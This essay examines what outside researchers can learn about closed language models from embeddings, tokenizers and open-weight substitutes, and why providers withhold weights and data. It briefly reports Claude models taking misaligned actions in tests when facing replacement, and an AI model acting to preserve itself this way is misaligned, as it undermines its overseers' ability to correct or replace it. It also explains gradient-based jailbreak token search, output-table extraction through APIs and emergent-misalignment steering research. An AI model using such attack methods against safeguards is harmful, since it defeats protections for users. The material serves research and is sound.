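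A token whose output vector is an average of other tokens' vectors can never be the model's clear first choice. Researchers can search for such tokens in the distorted table *WG* as well as in the real one, because if *w*₀ = Σ *a*ₖ*w*ₖ, then *w*₀*G* = Σ *a*ₖ*w*ₖ*G* with the same weights. Carlini and colleagues chose their five models from those available on 1 January 2024, three days before OpenAI shut down davinci. Recovering davinci's *WG*, if OpenAI had allowed it, could have shown whether any of the tokens that GPT-3 failed to repeat were of this kind, without OpenAI releasing anything.

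But it would not necessarily have given Watkins what he asked for. *WG* is a distorted copy of the unembedding matrix. It is also a distorted copy of the embedding matrix only if the model ties its weights. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method past the last layer. Someone with *WG* and a text's logits can solve for *G*⁻¹*h*, a distorted version of the last hidden state, but not for the hidden states of earlier layers, which the logit lens requires.

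### The restrictions that followed

After these results, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the calculation or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues do not state exactly what each company changed, but they discuss the options. A company can remove the logit bias, or refuse requests that combine it with log-probabilities, which would make the calculation about ten times as expensive. It can add noise to the logits. It can also make a model look wider than it is by attaching extra columns to *W* and feeding them random numbers. The researchers did this to GPT-2 small, which then appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. An outsider who measures a closed model's width today therefore cannot be sure that the result is correct.

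Some later OpenAI models fit this pattern. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had tried the settings one by one reported that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a logit bias but not a request for log-probabilities. That is one user's trial, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for accepting one but not the other. GPT-6 Astra lost the temperature setting along with log-probabilities, which suggests that the loss of log-probabilities may have more to do with how reasoning models work than with protecting *W*. Whatever the reason, researchers can no longer get next-token probabilities from GPT-6 Astra.

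### Using gpt-oss to investigate GPT-5

Companies can also reveal something about a closed model by publishing a related one. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use the same tokenizer as GPT-5. In September 2025, a researcher outside OpenAI used the gpt-oss embedding matrix to pick tokens that models might mishandle, then tested them on GPT-5 through the API. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

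The researcher began by measuring the length of every row in the matrix. About 936 rows had lengths of only around 2. Nearly all of them belonged to reserved tokens and to bytes that ordinary text rarely or never contains, as expected from Land and Bartolo's work. More surprisingly, many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites had lengths of around 200, not far below the lengths of about 245 for common words such as " accordingly" and " code". If these phrases were rare in training, weight decay should have shrunk their rows. The researcher had no firm explanation, and a reader objected that too many things affect a row's length for it to be conclusive without further experiments.

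In the main test, the researcher asked five models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows into English and name the language of each. The models were GPT-5, its two smaller versions and the two gpt-oss models, and each got four attempts per token. The published results cover 49 rows. GPT-5 was right on all four attempts for 18 of them and wrong on all four for 19. Claude 4, included as a control, was always right.

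The successes are good evidence about GPT-5's training data. Each of these phrases reaches GPT-5 as a single number, so the model can't work out the meaning from the characters. It must have learned what the number stands for, so the phrase almost certainly occurred in its training text. Claude has a different tokenizer, which presumably splits the phrases into familiar pieces. Its perfect score shows that the questions were fair, but it isn't evidence about what Anthropic trained it on.

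This is a rare case in which outsiders can tell with some confidence that a short string was in a closed model's training data. The inference works only for phrases that are single tokens, and it doesn't identify the source. The phrases might have come from pornography sites, but they also appear on GitHub, in spam projects and in lists of words for moderators to block. The researcher compared the number of GitHub search results for each phrase with the number of correct answers and found a rank correlation of 0.448, which means the GitHub ranking accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking by correct answers. As the researcher pointed out, a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common on the rest of the web too. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI trained on GitHub and weaker evidence that these phrases came from there.

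The failures show much less, because GPT-5 may have seen a phrase too rarely to learn it, and four attempts is a small sample. One phrase appears twice in the results, and GPT-5 translated it correctly two or three times in one row and never in the other. The rows may represent two tokens that look the same in print, or the difference may be chance.

It is also unclear how much the gpt-oss embeddings helped. They supplied the list of 50 tokens, but the test required only the public tokenizer and paid access to GPT-5. The researcher did not test a random selection of Chinese tokens, so it is not known whether choosing tokens with long embedding rows works better than choosing them at random. The embeddings also come from gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained separately from GPT-5. GPT-5 always recognised a phrase that means roughly "Beijing racing girls", while neither gpt-oss model ever did. Because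 the models share a tokenizer, researchers can test the same tokens on GPT-5 and gpt-oss, but they still can't see GPT-5's embeddings.

### What a tokenizer reveals about its own training text

A public tokenizer is a source of information about training data. OpenAI's tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The program that builds the vocabulary starts with single bytes and finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text. It joins that pair into a new token, replaces the pair wherever it occurs, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Each step adds a merge rule to an ordered list. The size of a token's number has no meaning within the model, but in these tokenizers the numbers largely follow the order of the merges. In the tokenizer that GPT-5 uses, "ocode" is number 84,879 and "ocoder" is number 107,224, because the program had to make "ocode" before it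 could extend it to "ocoder".

The order contains information because the program always chose the most frequent pair. Suppose the sample text was a mixture of several kinds, with a share αᵢ of kind *i*, and let *c*ᵢ(*p*) be how often pair *p* occurs per thousand characters of that kind, after all the earlier merges. If the program joined *p* when it could have joined *q*, then

Σ αᵢ*c*ᵢ(*p*) ≥ Σ αᵢ*c*ᵢ(*q*).

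An outsider can estimate the *c*ᵢ from any reasonable sample of English, Chinese or Python, which leaves only the shares unknown. For example, imagine a tokenizer whose text was a share α of English and the rest code. One pair occurs 30 times per thousand characters in English and 5 times in code, and another occurs 10 times in English and 25 times in code. If the program joined the first pair before the second, then

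30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 10α + 25(1 − α),

so α is at least 0.5. Suppose that at a later step the program preferred a pair with counts of 8 and 32 to one with counts of 20 and 14. Then 8α + 32(1 − α) ≥ 20α + 14(1 − α), so α is at most 0.6. Two choices have already narrowed the share of English to between 50 and 60 per cent, and a real tokenizer records many thousands of choices. Jonathan Hayase, one of Carlini's co-authors, and others developed this idea into a method for estimating the mixture of languages and code in a tokenizer's training text.

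Single tokens can be informative too. GPT-5's vocabulary includes "CHANTABILITY", the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", which often appears in capitals in software licences. It also includes the default user names of several Japanese message boards. Both kinds of text must have been common in the sample used to train the tokenizer.

All of this concerns the text the company used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text it used to train the model. Glitch tokens are the best-known result of such a difference. If a company builds its tokenizer from a sample with a lot of Chinese and then filters most of the Chinese out of the training data, the merge rules will still reflect the original sample. The shares also cover whole categories, so they can't show whether a particular book or test question was included.

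Ordinary text is enough to produce the token " newcom", because the fragment appears in every "newcomer" and "newcomers", and the program that builds the vocabulary counts fragments as readily as whole words. The token's presence is therefore no reason to think that the tokenizer's sample included stemmed text. Outsiders also can't tell from the merge rules whether GPT-3 itself learned from stemmed text.

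## Whether open-weight models can stand in for closed ones

An outsider who can't get GPT-5's embeddings can study those of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. This works well for questions about language models in general, such as how they store spelling. For a question about a particular model, such as why GPT-3 kept producing " newcom", an open-weight model helps only if there is good reason to think the two models work the same way.

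### The case for open models

Open-weight models are often the better choice for general questions. Researchers can read and change any hidden state, and other people can repeat an experiment years later because no company can alter or withdraw a downloaded copy.

The best open-weight models are also only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the leading open-weight models had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between two closed models from the previous November, GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). These scores are rough, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, from 148 to 159, is wider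 than the average gap. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Few universities have the hardware to run the largest open models, but researchers can use them remotely. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, eDIF, which give researchers free access to the hidden states of widely used open-weight models. Researchers can also change those hidden states with software such as NNsight. Some commercial hosts return log-probabilities for open models. None of these services can run GPT-5 or Claude, because they don't have the weights.

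### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues identify three problems with research on closed models. One, the "versioning problem," is that companies change models without renaming them and withdraw old models, after which nobody can repeat the research done on them. Another, the "credit assignment problem," is that a commercial product contains more than a language model. A product with a built-in calculator does better at arithmetic than the model inside it, so a high score may reveal little about the model.

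The "information restriction problem" is that a model's text alone often provides too little information. A doctor who used a model for diagnosis would want to know how confident it was. The doctor could ask for a percentage, but the number the model writes has no guaranteed relationship to the probability it computes. Linguists also use probabilities to test a model's grammar, normally by comparing those of a correct sentence and a slightly altered, incorrect one. If they instead ask a closed model which sentence is correct, they are testing its ability to answer questions about grammar, and that test favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

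| Purpose of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a task is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if researchers can deal with versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if they can also deal with credit assignment | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if they can deal with all three problems | Yes |
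| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes |

Companies could fix some of these problems without publishing any weights. They could let customers choose an exact version and promise to keep it available, though Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does this. They could also offer the bare language model, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3. Neither step would provide the hidden states that mechanistic research needs. Even open weights may not be enough to answer questions about training, which can require the training data and several training runs with different random starting points.

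Researchers often justify using closed models by saying that they perform best. Michaelov and colleagues reply that this claim is a comparison between models, so it is only as reliable as the researchers' handling of versioning and credit assignment. They conclude that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to choose a closed model.

This is a good reason to be wary of published rankings, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose a closed model proves a theorem that no open model can prove. People can check the proof whichever version of the model produced it, so the ability is real, but researchers do not yet have an open model in which to study it. If Epoch's estimates hold, they may have to wait only months for one. They could then study how that model proves such theorems, though the closed model may have worked differently.

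The three problems also make it hard to show that an open model is a good substitute for a particular closed one. Models can behave alike for different reasons, which limits the natural test of comparing their behaviour. If both refuse the same requests, for example, the open model's refusals come from its weights, while the closed product's may come from a separate filter. Even identical probabilities would not show that the models match internally, because two models with different output tables can give the same logits. Michaelov and colleagues themselves recommend studying deployed products to learn how AI affects its users.

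### How similar different models' embeddings are

If token embeddings were arranged in much the same way in all language models, an outsider could learn a lot about a closed model's embedding matrix from an open one. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, tested this on three families of open-weight models, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Models in a family share a tokenizer but differ in size. For each model, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, for every pair among the same 20,000 tokens. They then measured the correlation between one model's similarities and another's. Models with different hidden widths can be compared this way because each pair of tokens has a single similarity value in each model.

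Most models in the same family had highly correlated similarities. The exceptions were Gemma 2 and the larger Llama 3 models. The larger Llama 3 models do not tie their weights, and their unembedding matrices matched those of the other Llama 3 models, but their embedding matrices did not. Outsiders often don't know whether a closed model ties its weights, so they can't tell which of these cases it resembles.

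In Llama 3, the base models and their instruction-tuned versions had correlations close to 1. If the same was true of GPT-3, the base model's matrix would have been almost as useful to Watkins as davinci-instruct-beta's for studying the vocabulary as a whole. But a correlation like this is a poor guide to any one token, because each token in a set of 20,000 belongs to only 0.01 per cent of the roughly 200 million pairs. Instruction training could have moved " newcom" a long way without noticeably changing the correlation.

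Lee and colleagues also looked at each token's immediate surroundings. They approximated its vector by a weighted sum of its 10 nearest neighbours,

*e*ᵢ ≈ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*e*ⱼ, with weights that sum to 1,

and compared the weights between models. For most tokens the weights were similar, but for some they had nothing in common. Lee and colleagues suspect that these are under-trained tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp". If so, one model is least useful as a guide to another for exactly the tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins wanted to understand. GPT2-small and GPT2-xl, where the odd tokens lie at opposite extremes of distance from the centroid, are consistent with this.

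The similarity is still strong enough to be useful. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to make some behaviour more or less likely. Lee and colleagues took the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens in two models and found the matrix *A* that best converts one model's vectors into the other's. If *v* steers the first model, they steer the second by changing its hidden states to

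*h*′ = *h* + α*Av*,

where α sets the strength. With this method they transferred vectors for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy between Llama 3 models of different sizes, and they used transferred vectors to make GPT-2 less toxic.

An outsider can't do this with a closed model, because finding *A* requires both unembedding matrices and using it requires control of the hidden states. But Carlini and colleagues could have done part of the test. They recovered the output tables of two GPT-3 models, ada and babbage, which have the same vocabulary as GPT-2. An unknown matrix *G* distorted their copies, but they could still have tested for a linear relationship with GPT-2's table, because if *A* converts GPT-2's vectors into ada's real ones, then *A* followed by the distortion converts them into the distorted ones.

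Most closed models have no open relative with the same tokenizer, so evidence from unrelated models is more relevant to them. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares independently trained models by their outputs. It measures how much each model's next-token probabilities differ from one text to another, then checks whether the same texts are close together in different models. After the researchers converted the different vocabularies to a common set of outcomes, the agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. A linear probe trained on one model to distinguish eight categories of meaning was right 72 per cent of the time on that model and 66 per cent on others, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

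*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports almost identical relationships among 21 emotions in five small models. However, researchers can't use one model's emotion vector in another until they have learned how to convert it, as Lee and colleagues did with *A*. The paper also leaves open why the models agree. The shared pattern might come from learning to predict text, or from the way people write about emotions. These explanations lead to different expectations for a model trained on synthetic text, and outsiders don't know how much of a closed model's training data is synthetic.

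A closed model therefore probably places related words near each other, much as open models do. This inference helps with broad questions about meaning, but it is a weak basis for conclusions about a single token or about the input embedding table of a model with untied weights.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have studied emergent misalignment in both closed and open models. In early 2025, researchers outside OpenAI used the company's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers discovered this without access to GPT-4o's weights, and they found a similar effect in an open-weight Qwen model.

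Explaining the effect required hidden states, which OpenAI had for GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the company's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*ₖ*f*ₖ.

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *f*ₖ is a direction called a feature, and *a*ₖ is how active that feature is. Most of the *a*ₖ are zero for any given text. The researchers compared the *a*ₖ before and after fine-tuning and identified several features that they associated with misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the model behave badly, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved the model's behaviour.

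Outsiders had to work with open models. The researchers behind *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B and used a simpler method. They averaged the model's hidden states over misaligned answers and over good ones, and took the difference:

*v* = average *h* for misaligned answers − average *h* for good answers.

Removing the vector *v* from the hidden states made the model much less misaligned. Removing the same vector also reduced misalignment in versions of Qwen that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data.

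Both groups concluded that adjusting a small number of directions in the hidden states can control much of the misalignment. They used different models and methods, which makes the conclusion more likely to hold for language models in general. Qwen has been a good substitute for GPT-4o when the goal is to understand emergent misalignment as a phenomenon.

But it isn't known whether Qwen's *v* corresponds to GPT-4o's toxic persona. A difference of averages can combine several features. Suppose misaligned answers raise the activity of a persona feature by 4 and a sarcasm feature by 3, and the features' directions, *f*₁ and *f*₂, are at right angles and have length 1. Then *v* = 4*f*₁ + 3*f*₂, and its cosine similarity to the persona feature is 0.8. Removing *v* would weaken both features, and researchers couldn't tell from the improvement in behaviour alone which of them mattered.

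The most direct check would be to calculate *v* in GPT-4o and compare it with OpenAI's features, but only OpenAI could do this. Publishing the toxic persona direction alone would not help outsiders much, because they would have no GPT-4o hidden states to compare it with. Comparing how badly the two models behaved is also not very informative, because the groups trained them on different examples.

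### Anthropic's global workspace paper

According to global workspace theory, the human brain runs many specialised processes without our awareness, and we become aware of information when it enters a workspace that many of those processes can use. In July 2026 Anthropic published evidence that Claude has something similar. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is about how Claude uses information, and takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. The researchers studied four closed models. They did most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked the key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and did some analyses on Opus 4.6.

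The paper's Jacobian lens gives every token a direction at each layer. The researchers define the "J-space" as all the vectors that can be made by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. They split Claude's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. But when they asked Claude to think of something in a category and used the inside part to swap in a different item, that item reached Claude's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they used the outside part, scaled to the same size, the new item reached the top five in 5 per cent of trials.

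Anthropic invited several experts to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues describe an experiment in which the researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then said the language was French and gave the franc as the currency before the euro, but when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, regard the J-space as a close parallel to the brain's workspace, though with important differences.

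Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed a partial replication to the same collection. He and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, worked from an advance draft and used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model.

| Anthropic's finding in Claude | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping concepts changes what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
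| The model can hold a concept in mind when told to | Moderate success |
| The layers form distinct bands | Similar, but less clear |
| The lens finds concepts behind text in other languages and misspelled words | Replicated |
| Changing an intermediate fact changes the final answer | Some effect, but changing the answer directly always worked better |
| The lens finds intermediate steps in arithmetic | Not replicated |
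| The lens finds planned rhymes in poetry | Not replicated |

The work took little compute. Fitting the lens takes one backward pass through the model per hidden-state entry for each prompt. With a hidden width of 4,096, Anthropic's 1,000 prompts would require about 4.1 million passes, and the 25 prompts Nanda's group used would require about 102,000. The group also fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight high-end processors.

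Nanda considers the paper's core claims replicated. But the multi-step experiments that he found especially convincing in Claude worked least well in Qwen. For example, to name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first work out that the country is France. In Claude, swapping the country in the middle layers changed the answer more effectively than swapping the city, which suggests that Claude takes this intermediate step. In Qwen, swapping the city always worked better. The directions for France and Paris may simply be similar, so changing one partly changes the other.

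Nanda thinks his questions about facts may have been too easy, and that the failures in arithmetic and poetry may have happened because his group made mistakes or because Qwen is less capable. Outsiders can test all these explanations with harder questions and a stronger open model. If the effects still don't appear, they may be specific to Claude, or Anthropic may have misinterpreted its results. Outsiders could not tell which without access to Claude.

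Others have also used the method on open models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies it to Huginn, which runs some of its layers repeatedly, and to Qwen models. *JLence*, one programmer's reimplementation, runs on a Mac with small Qwen and Gemma models. Its checks confirm the code calculates the Jacobians correctly, which is easier to show than whether a model has a workspace.

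Similar results in different models could also come partly from the lens itself. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the lens favours directions with strong and consistent effects because it averages over many contexts. They argue that this tendency explains earlier results, but take no position on whether such directions form a global workspace.

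Nanda's group also found something new in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase, such as "what does it mean". The lens showed four such tokens when Qwen read ambiguous text, such as an opening line that might be either prose or verse. When the researchers steered the model away from them, it became worse at recognising puns, rhymes and other wordplay. For example, Qwen normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but after steering it just praised the egg's nutritional value. The evidence comes from six hand-picked prompts, and Nanda calls it preliminary. He suspects that models trained mainly on English do something similar, which the lens misses because no single English token expresses the idea. Anthropic has a version of the lens that covers phrases, so its researchers could look for this in Claude.

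## Why providers withhold embeddings and data

Companies seldom explain why they withhold a particular embedding table or dataset, but they have given general reasons for secrecy. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its architecture, the hardware, the training method and how the company built the dataset. Carlini and colleagues quote OpenAI's two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". Critics usually add a third, that training data contains personal and copyrighted text.

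These reasons are much stronger for some items than for others, though people often discuss them as if they applied equally to everything a company keeps private.

| Reason | Embedding matrix alone | All the weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Weak: it reveals little beyond the model's width | Strong: a competitor could run the model | Strong: a competitor could train on it |
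| Attacks and misuse | Probably weak, but untested | Strong | Moderate |
| Privacy and copyright | Weak | Moderate | Strong |

### What a competitor would learn

From the embedding matrix, a competitor would learn the hidden width, *d*. In a standard model with *L* layers, the layers contain about

12*Ld*²

parameters, 4*d*² in each attention step and 8*d*² in each small network. For GPT-J this comes to 5.64 billion, and adding the two token tables gives 6.05 billion, which is almost exactly right. But a competitor who knew only the width would have to guess the number of layers. At GPT-J's width, 20 layers would have about 4 billion parameters and 40 layers about 8 billion.

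The width is an even poorer guide to the size of mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks but use only a few for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion at a time, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

OpenAI treated width as sensitive in 2024, when it asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the figures for GPT-3.5. That request is evidence of the company's preference, but doesn't establish how much a competitor would have gained. Carlini and colleagues thought that recovering the output table only "slightly reduces" the extent to which a model is a black box. A competitor could also use the lengths of the rows to estimate how often each token appeared in training, and might find traces of training settings such as weight decay. These gains are small compared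 with having the model's layers or its training text.

Companies that publish weights usually still withhold the training data. OpenAI described its 2025 release of the gpt-oss models as part of an effort to make AI available to the many, but it published only the weights and architecture, not the training data, as Digital Watch noted in *OpenAI moves to challenge Meta and China with open-weight models*. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3. A company that has already released a model can't be withholding the data to protect that model, but competition could still explain part of the decision, because the company can reuse its methods of choosing and cleaning text in its next model.

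### Copying a model through its outputs

The companies' recent complaints about competitors mostly concern distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American companies, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. Google described frequent attempts to extract its models as "a type of corporate espionage" in *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026).

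In the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce training data for a reasoning model, and others asked it to grade answers. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence, but outsiders can't check most of its evidence, which came from internet addresses, account records and, in some cases, other firms.

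If Anthropic is right, its competitors learned a good deal from Claude without its weights, embeddings or training data. Distillation is therefore mainly a reason to restrict what an interface returns, and log-probabilities are an obvious candidate. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the stronger model gives token *k*, and *q*ₖ the probability that the student gives it. A student that sees only text learns from the one token the stronger model happened to pick. A student that sees the probabilities can instead be trained to reduce

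−Σ *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ,

which takes every possible next token into account. If the stronger model is 60 per cent sure of "sunny" and 30 per cent sure of "cloudy", one request reveals both figures. OpenAI has not given this as its reason for removing log-probabilities from GPT-6 Astra, but the concern would apply.

An embedding matrix might give a student model a head start by letting it begin with the stronger model's token vectors instead of random ones, provided it used the same tokenizer and either had the same width or converted the vectors. The student's layers would still need to be trained from scratch. Anthropic's account does not mention embeddings, and none of these complaints is evidence that publishing the matrix would make copying noticeably cheaper.

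Measures against distillation can also make research harder when they add checks to routes that genuine researchers use. Anthropic, for example, said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often.

The US government has taken up the companies' complaint. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible for extracting models and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In a memo the next day, the White House accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, Newsday reported. In July, White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Digital Trends reported that Moonshot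 had not publicly responded.

Around the same time, OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic, signed a letter urging the government not to impose sweeping restrictions on open-weight models. A company can oppose such restrictions and still keep its own best models private, but signing the letter suggests that OpenAI and Google do not think publishing weights is always too dangerous.

### Attacks and misuse

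An attacker who wants a model to give a forbidden answer looks for wording that makes the answer more likely. With only a text interface, the attacker has to try one change after another. Someone with all the weights can calculate in advance which changes are promising. Let *F* be the log-probability of the forbidden answer and *g* its gradient, a list of how *F* responds to a tiny change in each entry of the vector at one position. Replacing token *i* there with token *j* changes *F* by roughly

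Δ*F* ≈ (*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ) · *g*.

One calculation of *g* gives a rough estimate for every token in the vocabulary. This is the main reason white-box attacks are stronger than attacks through an interface.

The formula uses the embedding matrix, but computing *g* requires all the model's layers. An attacker with only the matrix could measure how far apart two tokens are but couldn't tell which replacement would help. The attacker could compute *g* on an open-weight model and hope the resulting prompt also works on the closed one, but this would use the open model's embeddings, so the closed model's matrix would add little.

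In principle, an attacker could also estimate *g* by trying replacements and recording how *F* changed. With GPT-J's dimensions, about 4,096 trials would be enough to predict the effect of the other 46,000 or so tokens. At best, this would take about a twelfth as many trials as testing every token, because the formula is reliable only for tiny changes and replacing a whole token is a large one. The attacker would also need the probability of a chosen answer, which closed models generally don't return.

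A published output table could be useful in combination with log-probabilities. If *w*ₖ is the row for token *k* and *h* is the last hidden state, then in a model that adds no separate constant to each logit

ln *p*ₖ − ln *p*ⱼ = (*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ) · *h*.

An interface that returns 20 log-probabilities provides 19 independent equations of this kind, but a hidden state as wide as GPT-J's has 4,096 unknown entries. An attacker would need probabilities for thousands more tokens, and OpenAI and Google restricted the known ways of getting them after Carlini and colleagues' work.

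The embedding matrix would also help someone find under-trained tokens, but a public tokenizer is enough to find many of them, and the company could use the same list of tokens to repair them.

No published test seems to have measured how much an embedding matrix alone helps an attacker. Researchers could test this on an open-weight model by giving some attackers only a text interface and others the matrix as well, then comparing their success rates. Until someone does, "probably weak" is a judgement based on how the attacks work.

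Misuse is a much stronger reason to withhold a model's full weights than its embeddings. Anyone with the full weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the company can't recall the copies. Anthropic makes a similar argument about distilled models, which it says are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. None of this applies to an embedding matrix on its own, because it can't generate text without the model's layers.

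Most training data is ordinary text that an attacker could already find, but a full list of sources would show them where to plant misleading or malicious text for the next model to learn from.

### Personal, copyrighted and embarrassing text

A company that published its whole training corpus would be distributing other people's books and articles. Even if a court allowed the company to train on a book, it might not allow it to hand out copies. The corpus would also include personal details from web pages, some of which their owners may have since deleted.

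Publication is possible despite these problems, as OLMo's developers show by publishing their training data. But a developer who plans to publish can choose sources with that in mind, and it is too late for a company that has already trained a model on a private collection to do this. The company could remove the doubtful documents and publish the rest, but a researcher who then found no trace of a sentence would not know whether the model had never seen it or the company had removed it.

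An embedding matrix contains far less personal information than the training data. Each row reflects all the contexts in which its token appeared, so it normally can't reveal any one of them. Most names, addresses and telephone numbers take several tokens to write, and the matrix has no row for the combination. There are exceptions, such as " petertodd", a single token that refers to a real person. Someone with GPT-3's matrix could train probes to look for hostile associations in that token's row, but would not recover the posts those associations came from.

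The full weights pose a greater privacy risk than the embedding matrix because a model can reproduce some passages from its training data. People who run the model themselves can try to extract those passages without usage limits or output filters.

Companies may withhold embeddings and data to avoid embarrassment, though they are unlikely to say so. The long embedding rows for Chinese gambling and pornography phrases in gpt-oss led an outside researcher to ask what OpenAI had trained on. However, those phrases were already visible in the public tokenizer, and OpenAI had chosen to publish the gpt-oss weights. A company worried about such hints would also have to keep its tokenizer private.

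### Finding and explaining faults

Secrecy also reduces safety, because outsiders sometimes find faults that a company has missed. Without the public embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, Rumbelow and Watkins would have had no reason to ask GPT-3 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". Carlini and colleagues warned OpenAI and Google that their interfaces were leaking the output table. Nine of these fourteen researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so they were not all outsiders to the industry. A competitor's staff may be among the outsiders best equipped to test OpenAI's products.

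A company's own interpretability team is often better placed than any outsider to study its models, because it has the weights, training data and checkpoints, and can ask the people who trained the model what they did. OpenAI's researchers could look for the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o itself, while outsiders had to study Qwen instead.

Companies also publish some findings that reflect badly on their products. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic disclosed that some Claude models had taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. But Anthropic still decides which results to publish, and outsiders can't examine the models' hidden states to investigate why they behaved this way.

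The same is true of the findings about Claude that Nanda's group could not replicate in Qwen. Both cases support giving outside researchers access to Claude's hidden states, but not releasing the embedding matrix, because the matrix would not settle either case.

### Retired models

The competitive reason for secrecy weakens quickly as a model ages. By July 2026 anyone could download Kimi K3, so a competitor would have little use for a model from 2024. An old model may still contain something valuable if the company still uses its design or token vectors in newer models.

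Some risks of publishing a model shrink as it ages, but privacy and copyright problems hardly do. Attacks on a model that nobody uses do no direct harm, though a prompt that works against one model sometimes works against related ones. Age doesn't make a model harder to misuse, but publishing it adds less danger once equally capable models are freely available.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it and that retiring models let the company concentrate on those most people use (ITPro, *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*). Running a model ties up hardware and staff, so these are reasons to stop running it, but they don't explain why a company wouldn't publish the files and let others run it.

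In the petition *Save GPT-4o*, some of the model's admirers asked for its weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence. By October 2026 the petition had 472 signatures, compared with 23,930 for one asking OpenAI to keep the service running, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). A coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the March 2025 version under a licence that would also allow commercial use. The coalition argued that OpenAI's 2024 assessment had rated the model low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy.

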